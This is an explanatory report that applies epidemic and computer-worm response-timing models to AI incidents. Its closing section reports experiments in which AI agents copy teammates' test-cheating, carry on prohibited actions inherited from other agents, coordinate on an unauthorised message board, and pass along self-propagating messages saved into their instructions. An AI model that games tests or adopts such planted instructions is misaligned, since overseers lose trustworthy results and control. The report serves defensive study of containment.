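Waiting reduces total infections in these models because the measure has to end while the disease can still spread, and because infection leaves people immune. An AI incident can easily meet the first condition. If a company takes its agents offline for two days and then restarts them with the same flaw and the same shared files, the misbehaviour can resume, in which case the shutdown has only postponed the harm.

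The second condition is much rarer. In the Tencent model of AI agents, a recovered session has no lasting protection, so letting more sessions go wrong doesn't protect the rest. Without immunity, the fact that a response only postpones harm is no reason to respond later. Suppose ten agents are misbehaving on day zero, the number doubles daily, a fix will arrive on day seven, and the operator can freeze the spread for only two days. There will be 320 misbehaving agents on day seven whether the freeze starts on day one or day five. But the daily counts from day one to day seven add up to 660 with the early freeze and 1,260 with the late one.

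The case for acting at once is even stronger if the company can keep the system offline until the fix is ready. The shutdown then limits harm in the meantime, as early measures limit infections in a country awaiting a vaccine. The fix can also protect systems that the problem never reached, so nobody has to be harmed for others to become safe. People who have fallen for a deepfake scam may gain a kind of immunity, because they are harder to fool the next time, but people can learn some of the same caution from a public warning without the loss.

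In one kind of incident, a later response could be better even without any immunity. Suppose a faulty feature harms 100 people on its first day, 200 on its second and so on up to 500 on its fifth, because more people use it each day for reasons that a pause wouldn't affect. A fix will be ready after the fifth day, and until then the company can switch the feature off for only one day. It should choose the fifth day, which prevents 500 harms instead of 100. This depends on knowing when the fix will arrive and on being unable to keep the feature off until then. If the company can keep it off for all five days, it should do so and prevent all 1,500 harms.

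## Estimates of what one week cost in the first COVID-19 wave

In Müller and colleagues' simulation of a generic disease, a week's delay added only 1.18% to total cost. Other researchers have fitted models to the first wave of COVID-19 and estimated that starting the same measures a week earlier would have reduced deaths by between about half and three quarters. Both results can be right, because they measure different things under different conditions.

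### The source of the UK inquiry's 23,000

The UK government asked people to reduce contact voluntarily on 16 March 2020 and announced a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was already clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. The inquiry's chair, Hallett, concluded in the *Module 2 Report* (November 2025) that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000.

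In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021), Knock, Whittles and colleagues at Imperial College London modelled seven English regions, with separate groups for each age band and for care homes. They adjusted the model's unknown values, including the transmission rate at different dates, until it reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions and test results. Then they reran the model with the changes in transmission a week earlier. Modelled deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600. The 95% interval for the second number is 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier response might have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

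Locking down a week later would have raised deaths to 132,800. The timing of the lockdown's end mattered much less. Lifting it two weeks earlier would have added about 9,400 deaths by December, though the uncertainty interval includes no increase, and lifting it two weeks later would have prevented about 8,300. In mid-April each case was causing only about 0.7 others, so there was no exponential growth for an extra two weeks of lockdown to interrupt.

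The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, criticised the inquiry's executive summary for saying that modelling had "established" the reduction. It also reported that Neil Ferguson, the Imperial professor who gave the inquiry this evidence, had confirmed that the model moved the voluntary measures earlier as well as the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier, which rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

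### Why it matters which measures move

A simpler estimate shows how the regulator's second point changes the meaning of the 23,000. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) relied directly on the growth of confirmed cases in England. Daily cases rose by about 21% a day at first and by about 6% a day under the voluntary measures, then fell by about 4% a day under lockdown. The researchers estimated that starting both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier would have cut total cases up to 1 June by 74%.

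That result is easy to check by hand. A week of growth at 21% a day multiplies cases by 3.8, so avoiding that week leaves an epidemic about a quarter of the size. If the government had instead gone straight into lockdown on 16 March, with no voluntary measures beforehand, it would have avoided a week of growth at 6% a day, which multiplies cases by only 1.5. Daily cases at the start of lockdown would have been lower by a third rather than three quarters. Most of the benefit in these estimates therefore comes from starting the first measures earlier.

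Arnold and colleagues also estimated that if lockdown had started a week earlier, it would have had to last 35 days instead of 69 to bring daily cases down to their actual level on 1 June. When cases fall by 4% a day, undoing one week of early growth takes about 33 days.

Their estimate for deaths is less reliable. They assumed that deaths would fall in proportion to cases, which gives 34,000 fewer deaths in total and 21,000 fewer in hospitals. They place more trust in the hospital figure because lockdown did less to control outbreaks inside care homes. Knock and colleagues modelled care homes separately and found that infections there kept rising after lockdown began. Care homes accounted for 28% of deaths, which is probably part of why Knock and colleagues estimated a smaller reduction.

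### Estimates from other countries

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled 3,142 US counties and the movement of people between them. They inferred from reported cases and deaths how transmission had changed after 15 March, then simulated the same changes starting a week earlier, on 8 March. The simulation had 54% fewer reported deaths by 3 May (95% interval 44% to 64%). Starting two weeks earlier reduced deaths by 89%. For the published version of the study, Lab Manager's *59,000 US Lives May Have Been Saved If Social Distancing Were Implemented* gives the two-week estimates as more than 59,000 deaths and more than a million cases avoided.

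The US researchers also simulated a second delay, after states relaxed their measures in May. Confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks before rising sharply, because people catch the disease well before a test confirms it. Late reports of misbehaviour could similarly mislead an operator who lifts restrictions on AI agents.

For Germany, *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* tested a shift of only five days. According to a later review, *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, this changed cumulative cases by a factor of at least three. Jonas Dehning, lead author of the German study, also co-authored the study by Müller and colleagues, so the 1.18% figure doesn't reflect a general belief in that group that timing hardly matters.

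### What the estimates assume

All of these researchers assume that people would have changed their behaviour in the same way a week earlier, which is doubtful. England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March, and some people were staying at home because the news alarmed them. The news was less alarming on 9 March, so a request to avoid contact might have had a weaker effect. The US researchers acknowledge that compliance may lag when people are less aware of the risk.

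The estimates also stop in early summer. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, as in the models where a temporary measure ends while most people are still susceptible. They estimate that the reproduction number during England's second lockdown was 0.88 and would have been 1.05 without immunity from earlier infections. With a smaller first wave, the government might have needed stricter measures that autumn. Some of the 23,000 people might therefore have died later in the year, although postponing infections would have brought others closer to the vaccine, which arrived in December.

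### Were infections already falling before lockdown?

The most serious challenge to the English estimates comes from Simon Wood's *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021). Wood used data on the time from infection to death to work backwards from the dates of deaths to the dates of infection. New fatal infections appeared to be falling well before lockdown took effect on 24 March. In Sweden, which never imposed a full lockdown, the decline seemed to begin only a day or two later.

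Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the Imperial model so that the trend in transmission could change at any time, rather than only on the 12 dates the original modellers had chosen to match government decisions. They also lengthened the average time between infection and symptoms from 4.6 to 5.8 days, and between symptoms and hospital admission from 4 to 6.5 days, because the original values didn't match the studies cited for them. Longer intervals mean that the people in hospital on a given day caught the disease earlier than the original model assumed. In the revised model, the reproduction number was probably below 1 some days before lockdown.

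Wood and Wit conclude that there is no sound basis for using the model to estimate how many people would have died if lockdown had started on a different date. A lockdown can't have caused a fall that began before it. Policy also changed so often in March that nobody can separate the effects of individual measures from each other or from changes in the weather. Wood and Wit refitted an early version of the model. They say the published version fixes some problems and puts London's reproduction number below 1 before lockdown, but keeps the 12 dates and the short intervals.

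There are two reasons to be cautious about the earlier peak. First, Wood tested the method on a simulated epidemic in which infections grew until lockdown and then dropped by 80% at once. The method placed the peak two or three days before lockdown, when the true peak was one day before, so it can date a sudden fall too early. Second, confirmed cases suggest that infections peaked later. Arnold and colleagues found that confirmed cases kept growing until between 3 and 7 April. If people reach hospital about 12 days after infection, as Wood and Wit assume, infections stopped growing between about 22 and 26 March, close to the start of lockdown. But Wood regards case counts as unreliable because testing was changing quickly.

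The dispute is mainly about which measures worked. If the voluntary measures were enough to bring infections down, introducing them a week earlier would still have removed a week of rapid growth, and the model that produced the 23,000 estimate moved those measures earlier too. Wood's results weaken the claim that a mandatory lockdown was necessary much more than the claim that an earlier response would have saved lives. It is still uncertain whether people would have responded as strongly a week earlier.

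Hallett also concludes that if the restrictions of 16 March had come earlier, lockdown might have been shorter, and "conceivably, it might not have been necessary at all". The government would have had time to see whether the milder measures were working. Instead, it imposed lockdown after seven days, when distancing typically took nine or more to show up in the data.

A week's delay can make little difference when people are already changing their behaviour. *Estimating time-dependent contact* modelled the island of Ireland and found no clear effect on hospital admissions from starting the second lockdown a week earlier. People had been reducing their contacts before the lockdown began.

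### Why one week can cost 1.18% or 48%

The 48% reduction in deaths is measured from the higher death toll, while the 1.18% increase in cost is measured from the lower cost. Measured as an increase, the week's delay in England raised deaths by about 90%, from 25,600 to 48,600. The closest figure in the simulated epidemic is the 7.56% rise in infections.

| | Simulated epidemic (Müller and colleagues) | England (Knock and colleagues) |
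|---|---|---|
| Effect of a week's delay | Total cost up 1.18%, infections up 7.56% | Deaths up about 90% |
| Doubling time before measures | About 7 days | About 3.6 days |
| People infectious at the start of the response | 0.01%, or 0.02% after a week's delay | Roughly 1% |
| Measures after the delay | Chosen again to minimise total cost | The same measures, moved by a week |
| Period covered | 455 days | Up to 1 July 2020 |

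The English doubling time follows from Arnold and colleagues' growth rate of 21% a day. The 1% prevalence is a rough calculation from that growth rate and the several million infections that Knock and colleagues' death figures imply.

Doubling the prevalence does more harm when many people are already ill. In Müller and colleagues' model, an increase from 1% to 2% of the population being infectious adds at least a hundred times as much to the daily cost as an increase from 0.01% to 0.02%.

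Different assumptions about later policy widen the gap further. After a delay, the optimiser in the simulated epidemic can choose a better schedule than the original one moved back a week. For a government that would otherwise have responded perfectly, 1.18% is therefore the least that a week's delay could add in that epidemic. The models of England and the US overstate the effect of a delay, because nobody in them reacts to a larger outbreak. If England had been heading for 132,800 deaths, the government would probably have imposed stricter measures, and frightened people would have stayed at home.

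The difference between deaths and total cost does not fully explain the gap. Arnold and colleagues' estimate suggests that a week's delay nearly doubled the length of lockdown, so the cost of the measures rose along with the harm. In the simulation, by contrast, the government pays for about a year of measures no matter when it starts. Delay is much more expensive when an early response could have controlled the outbreak quickly.

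So no single figure for the cost of a week's delay applies to AI incidents. If an operator can isolate and repair a few misbehaving agents in an hour, waiting a week might force it to shut down the whole fleet instead. If the agents need constant supervision regardless of when the operator responds, the same delay could add little to the total cost but still multiply the number of people harmed.

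## How response time must shrink as harm spreads faster

A week's delay allowed one doubling in Müller and colleagues' simulated epidemic but almost two in England in March 2020. Counting delays in doublings instead of days makes fast and slow incidents comparable. As a rule, if harm doubles twice as fast, responders have half as long to stop it. Simulations of a computer worm fit this rule well when the response reached every machine, but when it left a small gap, a fast enough worm got through however quickly the defenders reacted.

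### The response window

Harm with a doubling time *T* grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) in the time *D* before a response takes effect. If harm now stands at *h* and has to stay below a limit *H*, then *h* × 2^(*D*/*T*) must be less than *H*. Solving for *D* gives the response window:

*D* < *T* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present harm and the limit. Going from 100 cases to a limit of 10,000 takes about 6.6 doublings, so responders have about 6.6 days if cases double daily and 6.6 hours if they double hourly. *D* is measured from when harm stands at *h*, so if *h* is the first case, *D* is the whole response delay, including detection.

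Raising the limit *H* adds little time, because the window grows only with the logarithm of *H*. Doubling the limit lengthens the window by only one doubling time. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* notes that, with cases doubling every three days, even the extreme effort of doubling hospital capacity gained only three days. Slowing the spread helps much more. If an operator restricts how often AI agents can contact new recipients, and harm then takes twice as long to double, the window becomes twice as long.

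The rule takes the limit as given. Whether staying below 10,000 cases justifies the response depends on how severe the cases are, which the rule doesn't account for. The rule also applies only to exponential growth, so it doesn't fit a faulty release with a steady number of users.

### Setting the trigger

The same inequality shows how early a response of known length has to start. If *D* is the time from the trigger until the response takes effect, the trigger must be no higher than

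*H* × 2^(−*D*/*T*).

Suppose the limit is 10,000 cases and the response takes 24 hours. The trigger then depends on the doubling time as follows:

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 hours | Trigger | Window from the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.1 times | 9,060 cases | 93 days |
| 24 hours | 2 times | 5,000 cases | 13 days |
| 12 hours | 4 times | 2,500 cases | 6.6 days |
| 6 hours | 16 times | 625 cases | 3.3 days |
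| 2 hours | 4,096 times | 2 cases | 27 hours |
| 1 hour | 17 million times | Less than one case | 13 hours |

Suppose a response takes 24 hours. If harm doubles every week, the operator can wait until it reaches 90% of the limit before responding. If harm doubles every two hours, the operator has to respond before the third case. If it doubles faster than about every 1.8 hours, a 24-hour response fails even if it starts at the first case. The operator then has to prevent the incident or have a faster response ready, which in practice means an automatic one.

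The window shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, but the trigger falls much faster. Each time the doubling time halves, the trigger as a fraction of the limit is squared, so it falls from a quarter at 12 hours to a sixteenth at six. Overestimating the doubling time can therefore let cases far exceed the limit. An operator who expects cases to double every 12 hours will wait for 2,500 before responding. If they actually double every six hours, there will be 40,000 by the time the response works.

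British planners made an error of this kind in March 2020. According to *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, the government's scientific advisers agreed that cases were doubling every five to six days, until they received new estimates on 20 March. Cases were actually doubling about every three days, so they could grow eightfold before the effects of control measures appeared in the data. The official estimate implied that they would roughly triple in that time.

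Missed cases lower the trigger too. If monitoring catches one case in ten, a trigger of 2,500 actual cases means acting at 250 reported ones, and a trigger of two actual cases is useless because monitoring would probably miss both. Missed cases don't distort the estimate of the doubling time if the share that goes unreported stays the same, because reported cases then grow at the same rate as actual ones. A lag in reporting adds to *D*, so a monitor that reports six hours late turns a 24-hour response into a 30-hour one.

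### A test on the Code-Red worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. In July 2001, a worm called Code-Red infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated outbreaks like it to find out how fast defenders would need to react.

An infected machine sends *r* probes per second to random internet addresses, of which there are 2³². If *N* machines are vulnerable, it reaches them at the rate

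β = *rN*/2³².

At Code-Red's speed of 10 probes a second, with 360,000 vulnerable machines, each infected machine infects another every 20 minutes. At this infection rate, β, the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2/β, or about 14 minutes. Infected machines never recover in this model, so only the defenders or a shortage of machines left to infect can slow the worm.

Moore and colleagues compared two defences against a computer worm. Once active, filtering blocks every copy of the worm by recognising its code. Blacklisting blocks each infected machine a fixed time after that machine is infected. In an ideal internet where every machine took part, filtering kept infections below 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours if it began within two hours, while blacklisting had to block each machine within 20 minutes of its infection to achieve the same result.

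The response-window formula gives two hours and 43 minutes, which is close to the first result. That is how long a worm takes to spread from one machine to 3,600, or 1%, in 11.8 doublings. The simulated time limit is shorter partly because Moore and colleagues required 95% of outbreaks to stay under the infection limit, including those in which the worm finds several victims early and stays ahead of the average from then on. After four hours without any defence, the average outbreak had infected 55% of vulnerable machines, but one in 20 had infected 80% or more. Anyone who sets a trigger at a handful of cases needs a similar margin for unlucky outbreaks.

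The time available for blacklisting depends instead on how quickly each infected machine infects others. An infected machine finds a new victim every 20 minutes on average, so blocking each one sooner than that keeps the reproduction number below 1. This window is 1/β, where β is the infection rate per machine, or about 1.44 doubling times. Allowing ten times as many infections hardly lengthens it, because the outbreak grows again if blocking takes any longer.

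The same contrast would apply to AI agents. If an operator can only isolate misbehaving agents one at a time, it has about 1.44 doubling times to deal with each. If it can block the bad instruction everywhere at once, for example by filtering the service that carries all its agents' messages, it may have ten doubling times or more. An operator can therefore gain more time by investing in a way to block instructions everywhere than by only getting faster at isolating agents.

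Moore and colleagues also tried faster worms:

| Probes per second | Doubling time | Limit on infections | Filtering must start within | Blacklisting must act within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 1% | 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 83 seconds | 10% | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 seconds | 10% | About 2 minutes | – |

For filtering, the formula gives 21 minutes at 100 probes a second and 2.1 minutes at 1,000, so the window shrinks about as fast as the doubling time, as the rule predicts. The match is poorer for blacklisting, where 1/β at 100 probes a second is two minutes rather than three.

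Defenders can also slow a worm down. Moore and colleagues cite a proposal to limit how quickly each machine can contact machines it has not contacted before. If everyone adopted this limit, it could slow the spread by up to a factor of ten without disturbing most legitimate traffic. Growth would still be exponential, but the time available to respond would increase in proportion, so a tenfold slowdown would extend a two-hour window to 20 hours.

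### Why a fast response can still fail

The response-window formula assumes that the response stops all spread as soon as it takes effect. In the more realistic simulations, only some networks filtered their traffic. When the 100 best-connected networks did so, they covered 99.7% of the paths between networks. Yet at 100 probes a second, no reaction time, even under a second, could hold the worm below 18% of vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

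The remaining 0.3% of paths defeated the defence because filtering slowed the worm without stopping it, and a slower worm still grows exponentially. Suppose that after the response the remaining spread has a doubling time *T*′, and that a permanent fix takes a further time *L*. The remaining spread uses up *L*/*T*′ doublings, so the window becomes

*D* < *T* × (log₂(*H*/*h*) − *L*/*T*′).

With the earlier limit of 10,000 cases, a single first case and a doubling time of one hour, the window for a response that stops all spread at once is 13.3 hours. If the response only slows the spread, so that cases double every six hours, and the fix takes another 24 hours, cases double four more times and the window falls to 9.3 hours. If cases still double every 90 minutes after the response, they double 16 more times before the fix, and the incident passes the limit even if the response takes effect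 at the first case.

The position of the gaps matters as well as their number. The 99.7% coverage is for paths between networks; for paths between individual vulnerable machines, it was 98.9%. If the open 1.1% were distributed evenly, the worm would double about every 2.2 hours and spread from one machine to about 1,800 in a day, roughly 0.5% of the total. The simulated 18% is far higher, probably because the open paths were concentrated. Even when every network filtered its borders, 0.7% of pairs of machines could still reach each other, presumably because both were inside the same network. A worm that gets into a large network can infect the rest of it without crossing a filter. An operator who checks only the messages between teams of AI agents would likewise miss harm that spreads through a workspace shared within a team.

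Gaps also explain why it mattered more which networks filtered than how many did. With a two-hour reaction time against the original Code-Red, filtering by the 40 best-connected networks kept infections under 5%. Filtering at the edge of customer networks let infections exceed 25%, even when three quarters of all networks took part. The best-connected networks carry other networks' traffic, so each one that filters closes many paths at once. Among AI agents, their nearest equivalents are shared message services and the companies that run the underlying models.

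### Software worms in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, worms have spread repeatedly through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages. The worms steal a programmer's publishing credentials and use them to release infected versions of every package that person maintains. Anyone who installs one of those versions may have their own credentials stolen. Each case causes more, as in an epidemic, although the cases are packages and accounts rather than machines.

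The first of these worms, Shai-Hulud, spread over days. Checkmarx's *NPM Hit By Shai-Hulud, The Self-Replicating Supply Chain Attack* (2025) describes it as significantly contained on 18 September, two days after the company began tracking it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), on 23 September, when the worm had compromised over 500 packages. The alert could help victims clean up but came too late to limit the spread. A second version in November compromised 796 packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025).

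By May 2026 the attacks were much quicker. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded 84 malicious releases within six minutes on 11 May. The releases covered 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. The heise online article *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that an outside researcher discovered them after 20 minutes. Even this quick discovery came about a quarter of an hour after the first burst had ended. By the end of the day the worm had reached 169 packages.

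The best record of a response comes from the ChainDrop worm of 4 August 2026. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, gives the times of individual releases, from which one can count the infected packages at each stage:

| Time since first infected release | Event | Packages infected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | The worm makes its first automatic release | 2 |
| 43 minutes | First public alarm | At least 12 |
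| 64 minutes | npm starts removing infected versions | At least 64, with 152 more starting |
| 3 hours 45 minutes | Latest releases in the count | 444 |
| 8 hours 35 minutes | Some infected versions are still available | 444 or more |

Elastic Security Labs, the research arm of another security company, received an automatic alert about the attack at 5:39 a.m. Eastern time, about four minutes after the first release if the company meant daylight saving time. The alert still had to reach people who could remove the packages, and they had to decide and act. Those steps therefore took up most of the first hour, and a faster detector would have shortened it by a few minutes at most.

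An hour is still much faster than the response in 2001. Moore and colleagues considered 24 hours the minimum time specialists needed to develop and deploy a fix, and most machines infected by Code-Red remained vulnerable for 16 days. But the response to ChainDrop was only partial for most of the day. The government warning from CSA Singapore, *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), appeared two days after the worm.

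### Growth in bursts

ChainDrop didn't grow steadily, which breaks the rule's other main assumption. Going from one package to 444 in 225 minutes implies an average doubling time of 26 minutes. At that rate, responders would have had two hours and 50 minutes to stop the worm before it reached 100 packages. But it was already about to pass 100 when the removals started, after little more than an hour, because it had just obtained credentials for two groups containing 152 packages in total.

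In attacks like this, the size of a burst depends on how many packages a stolen account controls. On 19 May an attacker used a single maintainer's account to infect 323 packages in about an hour, the highest hourly count of any Shai-Hulud wave, according to Unit 42. The burst required no chain of infections, so a doubling time calculated from it would be of little use for predicting what came next.

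Responders can allow for bursts by leaving room for the largest one that a single new case could cause. The largest group of packages that ChainDrop infected had 141 members, and the next stolen account might add that many. To keep infections from exceeding 200, a registry would therefore have to respond by the time 59 packages were infected, even if its response took effect instantly. For AI agents, the equivalent of the 141 packages is the largest group that reads from one shared memory or takes orders from one coordinating agent. An operator can often find out the size of that group before an incident, and can reduce it by splitting up the group.

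### Responses that left paths open

Gaps in coverage also let the npm worms keep spreading. ChainDrop's first releases carried valid certificates of origin, because the attacker had taken over the maintainer's account and used the project's own release process. According to Likhith, any automatic check that relied on those certificates would have let the infected packages through. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that a month later, npm's malware scanning missed four new releases carrying a worm payload that researchers had already documented.

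Removing packages doesn't fully stop the attack either, because the stolen credentials still work. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, quotes advice that organisations treat any installation as a possible theft of credentials, even if they never used the package. Blocking the server that received the stolen data helped only partly, because the worm could also send data out through its victims' accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The attackers also changed servers on the same day, which made blocks on the old address ineffective. Unit 42 found that they registered the new address at 15:15 UTC and had it working within an hour.

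Speed can make a badly chosen response worse. The TanStack worm checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub credential still worked and, if somebody had cancelled it, deleted the files in the user's home directory. Cancelling stolen credentials is an obvious step to automate, but here it would have destroyed data on every infected machine where the check was running. Responders had to isolate the machine or remove the worm before cancelling the credential. A company that plans to respond automatically within minutes needs to work out the order of the steps beforehand.

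Separation between systems caps how far harm can spread, so it can limit the damage even when no response is fast enough. Grafana Labs, a software company hit by the TanStack attack, says in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intruders got no further than its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems. The company needed until 27 May, more than two weeks after the attack, to confirm this.

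### Worms that use AI

All of these worms carry the same code from victim to victim, so defenders can filter it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a worm in which a language model devises a new attack for each machine. The researchers ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, all with vulnerabilities they had planted. In seven days it spread to 20.4 machines on average, over about five generations.

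Growth from one machine to about 21 in a week implies a doubling time of about a day and a half, more than 150 times as long as Code-Red's. The early doublings were probably faster than this average, since there were only 33 machines and growth slows as fewer remain. On speed alone, people would have days to respond.

Defenders might have to use a weaker response, though. Moore and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that filtering works no better than blacklisting if a worm changes its form with every infection, because each copy then needs its own filter. If that holds for an AI-driven worm, defenders would have to isolate each infected machine within about 1.44 doubling times, or roughly two days at the pace of the experiment. With a filter that caught every copy, they would have had about five days to respond and still keep the worm below ten machines.

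In at least one recorded case, an attacker using AI moved faster than the laboratory worm. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft linked to a tool called CyberStrikeAI. The attacker planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes. Three servers are too few to estimate a doubling time, and nothing suggests that the attack spread by itself. But if defenders had responded as fast as npm did to ChainDrop, where the first removals came after about an hour, the attacker would already have controlled all three servers for some time.

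## Experiments on how bad behaviour spreads between AI agents

The worms in the previous section spread by running code on each machine they reached. AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour just by reading each other's work. In experiments from 2026, agents copied cheating, false claims and unsafe plans from one another, and in some set-ups each early case led to more than one new case. The experiments don't show how fast bad behaviour would spread in a real company, because the researchers chose how often the agents communicated.

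### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, recording the design and predictions before each one began. They covered six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

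Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its agents cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. The rate was 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, and 4% when the record held only honest work. The effect varied among other models. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

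Some agents copied a cheat even after it had been caught. In an experiment by Vaid, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. When a cheat had been accepted, a note saying that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Even an instant rejection can come too late if the cheat stays where other agents can read it. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the record would reduce copying.

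Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted.

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent planted to cheat in every round. Agents saw unlabelled code from six neighbours from the previous round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held that share to 12%.

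Copying the planted cheater can't explain most of the early cheating. Each network had 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, so 11% is about 21 agents, and at most six of them could have seen the planted cheater's code. A likely cause of the rest is that agents saw honest neighbours fail the test. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, and none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

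### Seeding, contagion and recovery

Wu and colleagues at Tencent built an epidemic model to explain events such as the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The model distinguishes seeding, when a session goes wrong by itself, from contagion, when a session adopts another's unsafe plan.

In the Tencent experiments, bad behaviour was much more likely to pass from one agent to another (contagion) than to arise on its own (seeding). The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, such as handling a customer refund or a security incident, and tested four models. On normal tasks, the agents carried out a prohibited action in 0–5% of cases. When they took over unfinished work from another agent that was already heading towards that action, they carried it out in 40–95% of cases.

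Agents were less likely to cause harm when asked to directly than when they took over from another agent that had already started. One DeepSeek model caused harm in 5% of normal tasks, 40% of direct requests and 85% of takeovers. A company that tests only whether its agents refuse harmful requests would therefore underestimate how likely they are to continue each other's mistakes.

The samples are small. Each model ran each scenario once under each condition, and even a model with no failures in 20 normal tasks could have a true failure rate of up to 13.9%. The unsafe work also came from a model with weakened safeguards, so agents might respond differently to mistakes that arise naturally.

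In the Tencent model, *R* is the number of handoffs multiplied by the chance of adoption, and the number of handoffs grows with the time a misbehaving session stays active. With *c* contacts per hour, an active lifetime of *L* hours and an adoption probability *q*,

*R* = *c* × *L* × *q*.

Faster quarantine shortens *L*. To keep *R* below 1, an operator has to isolate misbehaving sessions within 1/(*cq*) hours on average. If a session hands its work to two others an hour and half of them adopt the plan, the limit is one hour. It falls to 32 minutes if 95% adopt the plan and rises to 75 minutes if 40% do. The same kind of limit applies to blocking worm-infected machines one at a time.

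The 40–95% range is only a proxy for *q*, because Wu and colleagues measured whether an agent carried out the prohibited action, not whether it passed the plan on. Each test also stopped after a single handover, so no outbreak could develop.

They also found that agents may have more contacts than their operators realise. In the default set-up of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, one supposedly separate run could read information from another. The researchers supplied the address, so the test shows that a path existed but not that agents would find it. Still, an operator who counts only the intended channels could set too long a time limit for quarantine.

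### Estimates of the reproduction number

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when cheating should grow as agents pass code along a chain. Each agent sees *k* solutions that passed the tests for the agent before it. Suppose a small share *x* of those solutions are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one is then about *kx*, and a fraction θ of the agents that see one will cheat successfully. Honest solutions pass with probability *u*. Among the solutions that pass, the share of cheats is therefore about *kx*θ/*u*, which is *R* times the previous share, with

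*R* = *k*θ/*u*.

Suppose agents see five solutions each and 10% of those that see a cheat copy it. If 80% of honest attempts pass, *R* is 0.63 and cheating fades. If the problems are harder and only 30% pass, *R* is 1.67 and cheating grows, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats, even though the agents are no more inclined to cheat.

The chains behaved much as this formula predicts. Across all the problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard problems, when the code shown to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included comments justifying the cheat, the model's estimated *R* was above 1 and cheating increased along the chain. Hu and colleagues calculated this *R* from measured rates of copying and success. It describes growth per handover, and a handover can take any amount of time.

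According to the formula, a reviewer lowers *R* only if it lets through a smaller share of cheats than of honest solutions. If it lets through 10% of cheats and 80% of honest solutions, *R* falls to an eighth of its previous value. If it rejects half of each, *R* stays the same. In tests by Hu and colleagues, AI reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some honest solutions.

Copying rates again varied between models. After seeing ten examples from one cheating agent, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its solutions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed a problem and could revise its answer after feedback, it then cheated in about 25% of cases. A test that stops at the first attempt can therefore miss much of the spread.

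Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied messages designed to pass from agent to agent. The first agent passed the message on in 61% of its meetings. Later agents that had saved the message in the file that sets their basic instructions passed it on in 55% of theirs. If an agent passes the message on with probability *p* at each meeting, the number of agents carrying it grows when each has more than 1/*p* meetings, so at 55% two meetings each would be enough.

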